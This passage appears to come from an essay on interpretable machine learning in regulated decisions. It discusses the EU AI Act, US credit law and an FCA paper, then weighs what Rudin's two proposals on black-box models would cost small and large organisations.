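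The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once Article 13 applies to them, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A black-box model with good documentation and a credible post-hoc explanation could meet both requirements.

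In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Those reasons can also come from a post-hoc explanation. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019), staff from the regulator and the Bank of England described how this might work. They predicted mortgage arrears with boosted trees and used a second algorithm to identify the factors behind each prediction. They conceded that such methods may give only an indication of what a black-box model does.

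The FCA article argues for "sufficient interpretability", which depends on the decision and the reader. A rejected applicant wants to know the main reasons and what to change, while the manager responsible for the model needs to understand much more of it. This is a sensible point about explanations, but it leaves the choice of model to the lender. The article also assumes that a simpler model will often be less accurate, though the FICO challenge showed that the loss of accuracy can be very small on credit data.

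Small lenders may find it harder than large ones to meet a duty to explain their decisions. A big bank can hire people to test its explanations. A small lender that buys predictions from a black-box service depends on the seller for explanations and cannot check them. An interpretable model would end that dependence, if someone has built one.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin has proposed two rules that would go further than these laws. The first would ban the use of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Selling a black box in such a case could then count as a form of false advertising.

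How much the rule demands of a small organisation depends on what "exists" means. If it means that someone has already published such a model, the rule places little burden on the organisation. For example, a court that wanted to replace COMPAS could take the CORELS list for free and test it on local records. If it means that someone could build such a model, every organisation with a black box has to search for one. Step 5 is strongest here, because a clinic might be able to train a random forest with standard software but have no one who can search seriously for an interpretable alternative. The rule would then stop the clinic from using its own model.

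No search could fully settle whether a good interpretable model exists, either. CORELS can prove that no rule list made from a given set of conditions scores better on the training data, but it can't rule out a good scoring system or a rule list with better conditions. A seller could therefore never be sure of complying, and a rival could show that the seller had broken the rule by producing one good model. A large company could pay for a long search, defend itself in court and move on to another product, but a single academic paper could put a small company with one product out of business. Small companies that build interpretable models would gain customers, though, and so would consultants who adapt free ones.

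Rudin accepts that the first rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. Her second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, so that buyers could judge whether the black box is worth it.

The computing for such a report can cost as little as $2.45 for the seven classification methods discussed earlier, but staff time costs more. If an analyst on $50 an hour spends a week on the comparison, the report costs $2,000. That is 0.02 cents per prediction for a company that makes 10 million predictions, but 40 cents per prediction for one that makes 5,000. The smaller company may also learn little from the report, because detecting a difference of one percentage point can take about 4,000 test cases.

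Large companies can afford a careful comparison but may not want one. A seller could train CART on badly chosen columns, report that it was five points less accurate than its own model, and blame the gap on interpretability. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep organisations honest, but critics can repeat the comparison only if they have the data, which hospitals and banks often can't release. A regulator could instead publish a free program that trains a fixed set of interpretable models with sensible settings, and require everyone to run it. That would save small companies most of the analyst's week and make it harder for large ones to choose a weak model for the comparison.
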